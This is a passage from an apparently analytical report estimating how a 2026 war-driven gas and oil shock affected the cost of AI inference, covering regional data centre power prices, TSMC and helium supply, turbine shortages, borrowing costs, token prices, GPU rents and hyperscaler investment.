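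The half-year accounts end well before gas peaked in October. Equinix's later results cover only part of that period, but its managers knew about the prices when they presented the results. Third-quarter revenue rose 11 percent to $2.57 billion, and adjusted funds from operations, a measure of cash profit that property companies use, rose 20 percent, according to SmartArena's *Equinix v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšil tržby o 11 %* (2026). On 28 October, with European gas near its highest price since 2022, Equinix raised its forecast for the year (Equinix, 2026).

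Equinix also reported record new orders, worth $533 million a year, and "strengthening pricing". Its definition of new orders excludes changes in what customers pay for power, so expensive electricity did not inflate that figure. Equinix could charge more because customers wanted space.

Equinix's European customers may get higher power bills in 2027. After the 2022 gas crisis, the company raised many customers' power charges at the start of 2023, when it reset prices to reflect the cost of its hedges. With the same delay, October's gas prices would affect customers' bills next year.

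Rents at Digital Realty, another large colocation company, help explain why landlords insist on passing on power costs. In the first quarter, its new leases of more than 1 MW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had an average base rent of $209 per kilowatt per month (Digital Realty, 2026). Base rent normally excludes electricity. Drawing one kilowatt continuously for a month costs $58 at $80 per MWh and $146 at $200. A landlord that absorbed the $88 difference would lose 42 percent of its rent, and with it much or all of its profit.

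Pass-through moves the risk of higher electricity prices to the tenant, which can bear the increase more easily. H100 servers drawing one kilowatt can earn the tenant about $1,140 a month at $2 per chip-hour, so the same $88 is only 8 percent of its revenue.

Digital Realty's rents on renewed leases rose 5.0 percent in the first quarter. The company negotiated most of those leases before the war or in its first month, so the increase shows that landlords could raise rents but doesn't show that the war caused them to.

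Smaller operators had less protection. Early in the war, the trade publication Capacity reported that many operators lacked up-to-date information on how exposed each site was to gas prices. It advised them to find out which sites had fixed contracts and warned that no clean hedge existed for a shock of this size.

On 7 April, The Next Web (2026) wrote that the war was not making cloud computing "suddenly expensive", but that Europe was structurally exposed because it imports so much energy. Equinix's results are consistent with both points, because energy costs reach customers slowly.

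A 2025 European Data Centre Association survey, cited by MUFG, seems to suggest that European operators worry more about getting electricity than about paying for it. Sixty-seven percent of respondents named access to power as their greatest challenge for the next three years, down from 76 percent in 2024. The survey predates the war, so it doesn't show how operators reacted to it.

Mistral, the leading European AI lab, is less exposed than one might expect from its location, because it is building its own computing capacity in France and Sweden, where nuclear plants and hydropower supply most of the electricity. Gas still affects French electricity prices in some hours because France's grid is connected to those of neighbouring countries. Mistral is also much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic and has borrowed to buy chips, so unless its power contracts fix the price, it would find an increase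 harder to absorb.

### Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and India

When LNG prices rise, a data centre in Singapore pays more for electricity as soon as its power contract ends. In Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, long-term LNG contracts or government price controls delay the increase.

Equinix's costs in the region fit this pattern of delay. Its utility costs in Asia-Pacific rose by $13 million in the first half of the year, mainly because power became more expensive, but its profit margin there was the highest of its three regions and still rising. The figures combine countries as different as Singapore and Australia, so a sharp increase in one of them might not show.

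A shortage of data centres also gives existing operators in Asia some power to raise prices. Ang reports that a new data centre in Japan can wait up to ten years for a grid connection. A customer in Tokyo who objects to a higher power charge may therefore be unable to move to another data centre in the city.

By October, analysts were more worried about South-East Asia's growing dependence on imported gas. Vietnam, Thailand and the Philippines had been planning to import more LNG as their own gas ran low, according to China Daily's *SE. Asia's data boom faces energy squeeze* (2026). Christina Ng of the Energy Shift Institute, a think tank, told the newspaper that long LNG contracts make supply somewhat more certain but can't remove the risk of price swings. Several companies in Asia had recently signed agreements to supply data centres with clean power, which would reduce the data centres'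 exposure if the agreements fix the price.

India's data centres depend mostly on coal. Most of the smaller ones take whatever mix the grid supplies, Palit notes, while Google plans to run its new campus in Andhra Pradesh on wind and solar power through a partnership with the Adani Group.

### Data centres that companies have yet to build

In April, Epoch AI expected existing AI data centres in Europe and Asia to keep running, but thought that a 10 to 20 percent rise in total cost could stop some planned ones from being built. The table uses October's gas prices to check how close the war came to raising costs by that much. It is based on the costs of Colossus 1 and assumes that the owner has no hedge.

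| How often gas sets the power price | Average power price before and after | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always, as is nearly the case in Singapore | $80 to $200 | 12.7 percent |
| Half the time | $60 to $120 | 6.5 percent |
| A tenth of the time | $44 to $56 | 1.3 percent |

Only the first case reaches Epoch AI's range, and only if the price stays at $200 for as long as the data centre operates. Epoch AI points out that a developer deciding whether to build cares about power prices over many years. If the price stayed at $200 for two years out of five and then returned to $80, total costs over the five years would rise by about 5 percent.

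So far the large operators have kept building. Equinix's capital spending in the second quarter rose from $252 million to $442 million in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and from $95 million to $264 million in Asia-Pacific. Much of that money paid for projects Equinix had approved before the war. Land purchases are better evidence of new plans. In the same quarter, Digital Realty bought two data centres and more land in Malaysia, and a site in Marseille that can support up to 48 MW (Digital Realty, 2026). Around the beginning of April, when the strait had been closed for a month, Microsoft promised to invest $5.5 billion in Singapore.

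These companies have more money than most, so smaller developers may still have given up. New data centres in the Gulf face the risk of attack as well as higher costs. According to VectorShift (2026), the war delayed an Equinix project in Dubai but had a limited effect on its operations.

### Chinese AI companies

Mainland China gets only about 3 percent of its electricity from gas, Epoch AI reports. Coal supplies more than half, mostly from Chinese mines, and hydropower, wind, solar and nuclear plants supply most of the rest. The blocked strait could therefore barely raise the power bills of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, except through the price of coal.

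Chinese companies are weaker on two of the other measures. Some sell tokens very cheaply, leaving little margin, and American export controls have pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips that generally need more electricity for the same work. A rise in Chinese power prices would therefore hurt them more than it would hurt Google. The war gave them an advantage over rivals in Japan or Britain, but not over those in the United States, where power plants also had cheap fuel.

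### The ranking

The table ranks the groups by the share of profit they probably lost to 2026 power prices, whatever caused those prices. It covers data centres that are already running. For American companies, power prices rose mostly because of weather and growing demand, not the war.

| Rank | Group | Main reason | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators in Singapore without hedges | Gas sets the price in almost every hour | High for the price, low for how many operators had no hedge |
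| 2 | Operators without hedges in Britain, Ireland and similar markets | Gas often sets the price | Medium, for the same reason |
| 3 | American neoclouds | Thin margins and fixed rents, especially in PJM | Medium, because their hedges differ |
| 4 | Operators in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Much gas power, but contracts and governments delay the cost | Medium for 2026, low for later years |
| 5 | Mistral and other companies in France and the Nordic countries | Nuclear power and hydropower limit the effect of gas | Medium |
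| 6 | Large colocation companies | Hedges and pass-through protect them | High for Equinix in 2026, lower for 2027 |
| 7 | Hyperscalers | Mostly American power, long contracts and thick margins | High for Amazon, lower for Oracle |
| 8 | OpenAI and Anthropic | They rent, and electricity is a small part of the rent | High that the effect is small, low that it is smaller than for hyperscalers |
| 9 | Indian operators | Mostly Indian coal | Medium, because coal costs could rise |
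| 10 | Chinese AI companies | Very little gas power | Medium, because their power contracts are not public |
| 11 | SpaceX | Its turbines burn American gas, which became cheaper | Medium, because a cold winter could change it |

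## Costs that reach inference through chips, equipment and capital

Chips, other equipment, the building and interest make up more than 90 percent of the yearly cost of a data centre like Colossus 1. If these became 10 percent more expensive, the owner would pay $310 million more a year, slightly more than if the price of power doubled. The war could have raised these costs by disrupting chip production, making power equipment scarce or making borrowing more expensive. It did cut off much of the world's helium supply and lengthen the queue for gas turbines, but in the autumn the largest maker of AI chips was selling more than ever.

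### Electricity for chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, which burns a lot of imported gas. Epoch AI reports that TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8 percent of Taiwan's consumption. That electricity cost about $3 billion, less than 3 percent of TSMC's revenue.

Epoch AI's example of a $40,000 chip shows that the price of electricity used in chipmaking has little effect on the buyer's cost. If Nvidia has a gross margin of 75 percent, it pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, $10,000 for the chip. If electricity accounts for 3 percent of that, doubling the price of power adds $300, or 0.75 percent of what the buyer pays.

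The war hasn't raised TSMC's electricity rate. Taiwan's government kept the average rate at NT$3.78 per kWh in March, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan keeps electricity rates unchanged amid global energy uncertainties* (2026), and left it there in September. Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the state utility, Taipower, expected its fuel costs to rise by more than NT$120 billion ($3.8 billion) this year. The economy ministry is seeking NT$71.1 billion of public money before it changes the rate, according to Liu's *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher* (2026).

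NT$120 billion spread over all of Taiwan's electricity comes to about NT$0.38 per kWh, a tenth of the current rate. If customers eventually have to pay it, TSMC's costs will rise by less than 0.3 percent of its revenue.

Taiwan's chipmakers may face a bigger increase for other reasons. *台電研議科技大戶差別電價 每度恐漲25%以上* (陳, 2026) reports that Taipower is considering a rate at least 25 percent higher for large chip factories and AI data centres. The aim is to pay for new gas plants over 15 years instead of 30, because technology companies are switching to renewable energy. The government hasn't decided yet. The change would cost TSMC roughly $780 million a year at its 2024 consumption.

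A physical shortage of gas would do far more damage than a high price. If Taiwan ran short and rationed electricity, TSMC would lose production. TSMC took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter, so a one-week shutdown would cost it about $3.6 billion in revenue, more than it spent on electricity in all of 2024. AI companies would then compete for fewer chips, which could raise chip prices by much more than any rise in TSMC's costs.

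TSMC can't avoid this risk with its own power supply. It reports that renewable energy provided only 11.4 percent of the electricity at its Taiwanese factories in 2025. In April the company told investors that the government had secured enough LNG to last through at least May (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to ration energy for other businesses before chip factories, and thought the United States might step in to keep Taiwan supplied.

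TSMC's results show no sign of rationing. Its third-quarter revenue beat its July forecast of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026).

### Helium

Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers during etching, to carry other gases and to find leaks. It has no practical substitute for these uses. Companies extract it from natural gas, so when Qatar stopped processing gas in March, the world lost about 30 percent of its helium supply.

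The credit rating agency Moody's warned in April that the loss of Qatar's helium threatened the chip supply behind about $650 billion of planned AI investment, but said stocks were containing the problem for now. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI economy runs on helium* that the world produced about 184 million cubic metres of helium in 2025 and used about 170 million. Without Qatar's output, production would fall to roughly 129 million, 41 million short of demand.

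The helium shortfall meant that some buyers had to go without or draw on storage, but not necessarily chipmakers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that chipmakers use 24 percent of the world's helium, or about 41 million cubic metres a year, which is about the same as the shortfall. Even without Qatar, the world was producing three times as much as they needed, and they could afford to outbid most other buyers. The gas company Linde also opened a storage cavern in Texas in 2025 that can hold more than 85 million cubic metres. If it was full, it could cover the whole shortfall for two years.

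Moving the gas was harder. Liquid helium lasts only about 45 days in its containers, so factories need regular deliveries. Taiwan was especially dependent on Qatar, which supplied nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea's two big memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had enough helium to last until at least June and were paying extra for American supplies.

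The shortage worsened when Russia restricted helium exports in April and China temporarily banned them on 10 July. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

The helium shortage lasted into the autumn. On 23 October the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Two weeks later, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that one of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, had limited deliveries. Sophia Hayes, a chemist interviewed for the article, had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

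That is weak evidence about smaller chipmakers, but TSMC's record sales make a serious loss of AI chips unlikely. In April, its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, warned that the war would probably raise the prices of some chemicals and gases. TSMC's gross margins of 66.2 percent in the first quarter, 67.7 percent in the second and 66.4 percent in the third suggest that more expensive materials cost it little.

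In July, Huang had predicted the third-quarter fall and attributed it mainly to the start of production with a new manufacturing process (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). He expected that process to take 3 to 4 percentage points off the margin, a larger reduction than doubling TSMC's power bill would cause. Strong demand may have hidden a small increase in the cost of materials.

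Some chips became much more expensive, but largely before the war could have caused it. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*, from April, cites a BlackRock note saying that microchip prices had risen 17-fold in a year. The figure presumably covers only certain types of chip, since TSMC's revenue has not risen by anything close to that. BlackRock attributed the rise to demand, and the war had been going on for less than two months of that year.

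### Turbines, transformers and diesel

The war gave Gulf governments a reason to buy more power plants than they normally need. Karim Amin, who runs the gas business at the German turbine maker Siemens Energy, said that 15 percent spare capacity was no longer enough now that power plants had become targets, and that this had raised turbine prices (Steitz, 2026, *Iran war adds to AI boom as demand for gas turbines rises*). Data centres accounted for about a quarter of the company's turbine backlog, so AI companies and Gulf governments were competing for the same machines.

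Factories can't expand quickly enough to serve both. In June, Siemens Energy raised its forecast for the world gas turbine market from 90–100 GW a year to 110–120 GW, and it had no free capacity until 2028 (S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026)). A manager at Mitsubishi Power, a Japanese competitor, said delivery times across the industry had reached five years. The war probably explains only a small part of the shortage, because the queues were long before it began and S&P Global attributes the higher forecast to data centres.

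A moderate rise in turbine prices has little effect on the cost of inference. If a gas plant costs $2,500 per kilowatt to build and the owner has to recover a tenth of that every year, a 10 percent increase in the cost of the whole plant adds about $2.85 per MWh to the cost of its electricity. For a data centre the size of Colossus 1, that is $10 million a year, or 0.3 percent of its total cost. The increase applies only to electricity from new plants.

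Waiting for a turbine can cost much more. If the owner of Colossus 1 had bought all the site's chips but had no power for them, depreciation and interest would come to $258 million a month, almost as much as the site's electricity costs in a year. A careful developer would order the chips later, but would then lose the income from them.

Delivery times for transformers and other grid equipment are also getting longer. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported in August that factory capacity was limiting supply, and expected this to continue until at least the end of the decade. The Gulf's extra orders go to some of the same manufacturers.

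Diesel became far more expensive, but data centres use very little. If a site like Colossus 1 ran its backup generators at full load for 20 hours a year and got 14 kWh from each gallon, the fuel would cost about $3.7 million a year at September's American price of $6.29 a gallon, or 0.1 percent of the total. Expensive diesel also raises the cost of transporting materials and running construction machinery, but chips account for most of the investment in an AI data centre.

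### Borrowing costs

Expensive oil can make computing more expensive even where electricity stays cheap, because the inflation it causes may keep interest rates high.

If the owner of Colossus 1 borrowed the full $12.9 billion and repaid it evenly over five years, an interest rate one percentage point higher would cost $65 million a year. Doubling the power price from $80 to $160 per MWh would cost $286 million a year, so interest rates would have to rise by about 4.4 points to add as much cost.

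The table compares the changes discussed here for a data centre with the same costs as Colossus 1.

| Change | Extra cost per year | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, equipment and building cost 10 percent more | $310 million | 9.2 percent |
| Power price doubles from $80 per MWh | $286 million | 8.5 percent |
| Borrowing costs rise by 1 percentage point | $65 million | 1.9 percent |
| Power price rises 11 percent, the American average for 2026 | $31 million | 0.9 percent |
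| Chip factories' power price doubles and buyers pay for it | $23 million | 0.7 percent |
| A new gas plant costs 10 percent more | $10 million | 0.3 percent |

American power prices rose by an average of 11 percent, mostly because of the weather. A rise of half a percentage point in borrowing costs would cost an owner of computing equipment just as much. The war could therefore more plausibly have raised the cost of computing in the United States through interest rates than through fuel prices.

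The effect would be larger for a company that repays its whole loan at the end, because it pays interest on the full $12.9 billion throughout. Each extra percentage point of interest would then cost $129 million a year. A company that already has a fixed-rate loan would pay nothing extra until it borrowed again. Hyperscalers can also pay for much of their equipment from their own profits, which neoclouds are less able to do.

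It is hard to say how much of any increase in borrowing costs is due to the war, because AI companies' heavy borrowing may also lead lenders to charge them more. Central banks often ignore a brief jump in oil prices, but the second surge in the autumn made lasting inflation more likely.

### Gulf money and attacks on data centres

Gulf investors have reportedly committed up to $300 billion to AI, which Epoch AI estimates at tens of billions a year. Epoch AI expected the industry's total investment to exceed $1 trillion a year soon. If companies had to replace $50 billion of Gulf money with capital that cost two percentage points more, they would pay an extra $1 billion a year, only 0.1 percent of that $1 trillion.

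Losing Gulf investment would be harder on AI labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which need outside investors to cover their losses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a memo leaked in 2025 that the Middle East could easily provide $100 billion or more in capital.

The Gulf states still seem to have money to invest in AI. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) said in March that they would not change their investment plans, and the Gulf states were still rich and committed to AI in August, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Their oil income is probably close to normal, apart from higher shipping and insurance costs, because they are exporting most of their oil again and selling it for more than before the war. Rebuilding and defence will still compete with AI for that income.

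Iran's attacks have done more to raise the cost of computing in the Gulf. CNN counted at least five data centres in the region that Iran or the United States had attacked by early August. Iran hit an Amazon site in Bahrain for the second time on 21 July, and its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets. Insurance has become much more expensive where companies can get it. For a site worth as much as Colossus 1, paying an extra 1 percent of its value for insurance each year would raise total costs by 3.8 percent, twice the effect of a one-point rise in interest rates.

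The Revolutionary Guards have also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, which is under construction for OpenAI. Its first stage is supposed to provide at least 1 GW, a tenth of what OpenAI plans in the United States, and the full project 5 GW. Losing it would make computing capacity scarcer and could raise the price of renting it elsewhere. But Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centres. Electricity costs more in the UAE than in the United States, so moving a project to America could lower its running costs if the developer found a site with power.

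### Whether Nvidia is the most exposed

Olson argued in March that Nvidia was perhaps the most exposed company because its chips come from Taiwan and its customers might build fewer data centres. Higher production costs, however, would have little effect on its profit. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia makes a gross profit of $30,000 on a $40,000 chip, so a 10 percent rise in its suppliers' prices would reduce that profit by $1,000, or 3.3 percent.

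Nvidia has more to lose if expensive power deters its customers. If a European data centre pays $200 per MWh instead of $80, a chip that uses as much power as an H100 costs $7,500 more to run over five years. To offset that, Nvidia would have to cut the chip's price by 19 percent and lose a quarter of its gross profit on the sale. When chips are scarce, however, it can sell the chip at full price to a customer with cheaper power.

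The war didn't cause a fall in data centre construction, which Olson reasonably argued would hurt Nvidia badly. The hyperscalers' AI investment had passed $700 billion by June, according to Steitz, compared with the $635 billion that four of them had planned before the war. In July, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to slightly above 40 percent, from above 30 percent in April.

Nvidia's dependence on Taiwan is still a serious risk. Its high profit margin won't help if TSMC can't make its chips, and it has no comparable alternative for its most advanced products. A halt at TSMC would also hurt Nvidia's main competitors, since TSMC makes AI chips for AMD, Google and Amazon. But Google and Amazon could keep renting out the chips they already own, probably at higher prices, while Nvidia would have little left to sell.

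## What AI prices, margins and investment did after March 2026

In March, different commentators expected technology companies to cut investment, AI services to become more expensive, or margins to shrink. By the end of October, the four biggest spenders had raised their planned spending for 2026 by at least $85 billion. The most capable models did become more expensive, and Anthropic's computing costs rose faster than its revenue in the third quarter. Electricity could account for only a small part of either change.

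### Token prices

Beaufils advised businesses to prepare for computing costs to double or triple, and by one comparison they have. In December 2025, OpenAI charged developers $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, according to TestingCatalog (2025). Its most capable model now, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 and $40, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

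The table also includes prices from Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Enterprise DNA's *GPT-6 Astra's API price lands at 2.5x the prior flagship's rate* and Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
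| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4 | $20 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |

OpenAI's top price rose because it added a more expensive class of model, while still selling a cheaper one for everyday work. A job with 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would have cost $19.25 with GPT-5.2. The same job costs $64 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $16 with GPT-6.2 Sol, so a customer who switched from GPT-5.2 to Sol pays 17 percent less. OpenAI also sold a Pro version of GPT-5.2, with which the job would have cost $231.

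The timing doesn't fit an energy shock either. Both companies cut the price of their best model by 20 percent in November, weeks after European gas reached its highest price since 2022. OpenAI charged more for rereading stored text, but the companies' standard prices for input and output matched each other before and after the cuts, which suggests that each company watches what the other charges.

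OpenAI justified the price of GPT-6 Astra by saying the model finishes tasks with fewer tokens and retries, so each task costs less. When OpenAI set new prices for its smaller GPT-5.6 models in July, it also wrote about making each generation do more work at a lower cost.

### The cost of a task

Tests only partly support OpenAI's claim. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra used about 10 percent fewer output tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on general problems but cost roughly 75 percent more per task, MindStudio reports. On the firm's coding tests, the two models cost about the same, according to a passage Willison quotes.

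A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough for a real project, Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $12.82 per task at its highest effort setting. Fable 5.2 scored nearly the same for $6.72 at a lower setting, although its tokens cost twice as much. Franzen reports that Fable cost $44.70 per task at its own highest setting and scored worse than it did one setting below.

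The cost of a Fable task varied more than sixfold depending on the setting. Electricity is probably less than 2 percent of the list price of tokens, so no plausible rise in power prices could change a customer's bill as much.

### Subscription limits

A company can also raise prices by letting subscribers do less for the same monthly fee. The best-documented complaints came in September, after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which it said cost up to 45 percent less than its predecessor. But two days later, a summary of posts on a Reddit forum said that Max plan subscribers were using up their five-hour allowance in as little as 15 to 20 minutes (paddo, *Two Meters*, 2026).

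Both could be true, because the saving applied only to customers who pay by the token. Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens and kept its other prices the same. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so the discount did not increase their usage allowance, and the new model used it up faster.

Forum complaints are weak evidence of how many subscribers this affected, and they don't show that Anthropic lowered the limits. But they show how a subscription can become worth less when a model does more work per request. It can also become worth more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, so subscribers can get more done within their limits.

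### What it costs to rent a chip

Chip rents rose much more clearly than token prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year rental contracts for the H100, the kind many smaller AI companies sign. Tunguz, an investor, follows short-term rents for the newer B200. IntuitionLabs compares providers' list prices, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives medians of the prices that 75 providers post online.

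| Measure | Earlier rent per chip-hour | Later rent per chip-hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38 percent |
| B200, short-term | $2.31, early March 2026 | $4.95, late April 2026 | +114 percent |
| H100, reserved in advance at Amazon | $5.19, August 2026 | $5.97, October 2026 | +15 percent |
| H100, Runpod | $3.29, August 2026 | $3.99, October 2026 | +21 percent |
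| Newest chips, median posted price | $2.12, October 2024 | $5.45, November 2026 | +157 percent |
| Oldest chips, median posted price | $1.77, October 2024 | $1.06, November 2026 | −40 percent |

The rows measure different kinds of rental, so only the change within each row means much. In the last two rows, the mix of chips and providers also changed over time.

Almost all of the increase in H100 contract prices came before the war. According to SemiAnalysis, the rent passed $2 in late January and rose another 15 to 20 percent by the middle or end of February, which puts it at $2.30 or more. The newsletter attributes the increase to a rush of demand from coding agents, image and video generators, and users of open models. Memory chips had also become four to five times as expensive within a year, and server makers had raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen.

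The B200's rent more than doubled during the first two months of the war, rising by $2.64 an hour. If a B200 uses 2.3 kW including cooling, like the newer chips that Google rents from SpaceX, a rise in the power price from $80 to $200 per MWh would add 28 cents an hour. To explain the whole increase, the power price would have had to rise by more than $1,100 per MWh, and in PJM it was about the same in March and April as a year earlier. Tunguz found that jumps in the B200's rent since September 2025 had coincided with or followed the release of major AI models.

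The autumn increases are also too large for electricity costs to explain. Amazon raised its price for an H100 by 78 cents an hour and Runpod by 70 cents, while the same rise to $200 per MWh would cost the owner only 17 cents an hour.

### Margins

Higher rents for computing capacity reduced margins. Anthropic's computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, when it had to rent capacity at short notice. If electricity made up 4 percent of computing costs, it accounted for about 2 of the original 48 cents. Electricity prices would have had to rise about sixfold to explain the 10-cent increase.

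OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. The cloud companies gained from the shortage because they own the scarce chips. Amazon's cloud margin had reached 39.4 percent by the second quarter.

The cloud companies' cash flow looks much worse than their margins. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow, the money left after paying running costs and buying buildings and equipment, of $62 billion in the year to September, down 70 percent from the previous year. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

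Higher energy prices can explain only a small part of that $147 billion drop. In the earlier example, a 41 percent rise in power prices cost an unhedged AWS $720 million a quarter. If all four companies had paid that much extra each quarter for a year, the total would be $11.5 billion, or 8 percent of the drop. Google attributed its negative cash flow to investment, inventory of the AI chips it sells, and a European Commission fine.

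Meta has a different margin problem. It told investors that its Muse AI needs a great deal of computing to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Until then, its advertising profit has to cover much of the cost of running Muse.

### Investment plans

Before the war, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $635 billion in 2026, according to The American Bazaar. Otto warned in March that high oil prices could force them to revise those plans.

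The companies revised their plans upwards. The table uses their own guidance for 2026, which Fitzgerald compiled, except for Microsoft's January figure, which is an estimate. Where a company gave a range, the change is calculated using the midpoint.

| Company | Plan in October | Change since January | Change since July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Up to $30 billion more | $5 billion less |
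| Amazon | $220 billion | $20 billion more | None |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $20 billion more | None |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $15 billion more | $2.5 billion more |
| All four | $720–740 billion | Up to $85 billion more | $2.5 billion less |

The October total is 13 to 17 percent higher than the $635 billion planned before the war. The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and all expect to spend more in 2027.

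Servers and memory also became more expensive, so some of the extra $85 billion to $105 billion probably paid for higher prices rather than more computing. Those higher prices could include a small effect of the war on materials and equipment. But Otto expected the companies to become less willing to spend, and that clearly didn't happen.

The spending has made some hyperscalers more dependent on lenders. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that soaring infrastructure costs are pushing some of Microsoft's rivals to raise more money on capital markets. The Information's March warning about borrowing costs therefore applies more strongly now, because in March the hyperscalers could pay for more of their investment themselves.

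### Cuts and delays

Microsoft made the only cut in the October guidance, lowering its planned spending by $5 billion, or less than 3 percent. It said other companies were late in delivering computing capacity to it, which suggests that it would have spent the money if it could.

SemiAnalysis reports that some smaller operators postponed or abandoned projects early in the year because the cost of servers had reduced their expected returns. This began before the war and made the chip shortage worse.

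Company-wide investment totals are a poor way to detect energy-related cancellations in Europe and Asia, where such cancellations are most likely. Amazon could drop a site in Britain and spend the money in Ohio without changing its guidance, and private developers don't publish guidance. The war delayed Equinix's project in Dubai, though not necessarily because of energy costs.

### AI and the world economy

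Staiger feared that the war would hurt AI investment by weakening the world economy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has since found that AI investment has had a strong effect on the economy, making up for part of the damage from the war.

In its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), the IMF forecast growth of 3.0 percent for the year and judged that strong demand for AI technology was partly offsetting the energy shock. The evidence was clearest in the countries that make AI hardware. In the first quarter, annualised growth in Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia beat the IMF's April forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while growth in the rest of the world was 0.3 points lower than forecast. South Korea grew at an annualised 7.5 percent, compared with a forecast of 1.8 percent, even though it imports much of its energy from the Middle East.

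The IMF's July forecast assumed that the Strait of Hormuz would start to reopen that month. In October the IMF moved that date to March 2027 and raised its assumed oil price for 2026 from $89 a barrel to almost $96. It still raised its growth forecast to 3.1 percent, largely because of AI investment (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). That is about the same growth as in the IMF's most optimistic April scenario.

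Factors other than AI also limited the damage. The IMF estimates that closing the strait would have cut this year's growth by 0.9 percentage points if suppliers had not responded. Rerouted exports, extra production elsewhere, stored oil and lower global dependence on oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 points, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The effect of AI investment is additional to this reduction.

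The benefits are also uneven. The IMF lowered its forecasts for 47 percent of economies. It expects the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by at least 10 percent this year. Energy importers that have little part in the AI boom face more expensive imports and falling real incomes. The IMF also expects underlying inflation in the United States and the euro area to stay above 2 percent until mid-2028, which could keep interest rates high for companies that borrow to build data centres.

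### Why the causes are hard to separate

At least four other things changed the cost of AI in 2026. Chips were scarce, demand rose, agents took on longer tasks, and models and software became more efficient. They affect the cost of a task in different ways:

cost per task = tokens per task × chip rent per hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour

Suppose scarcity raises the rent of a chip from $2.00 to $2.80 an hour, better software doubles the tokens the chip produces per hour, and an agent uses three times as many tokens per task. Each token becomes 30 percent cheaper, but each task costs 110 percent more. If power also rises from $80 to $200 per MWh and the owner passes on the full cost, the rent rises to $2.97 and the task costs 123 percent more than it did originally.

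Energy raised the final cost in this example by 6 percent. Token prices still fell, and the cost of tasks rose mostly because the tasks were longer, so someone who looked at only one of these measures could miss the effect of energy or overestimate it.

The causes also affect each other. When tokens get cheaper, people tend to use more of them, which makes chips scarcer. Chip owners can then pass on to customers a higher power bill that they would otherwise have to absorb.

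### Comparing regions with cheap and expensive gas

One way around this problem is to compare regions. Chip shortages, new models and efficiency gains affect the whole world, while the war raised gas prices far more in Europe and Asia than in the United States. If energy were an important part of the price of AI, AI run in American data centers should have become cheaper relative to AI run elsewhere.

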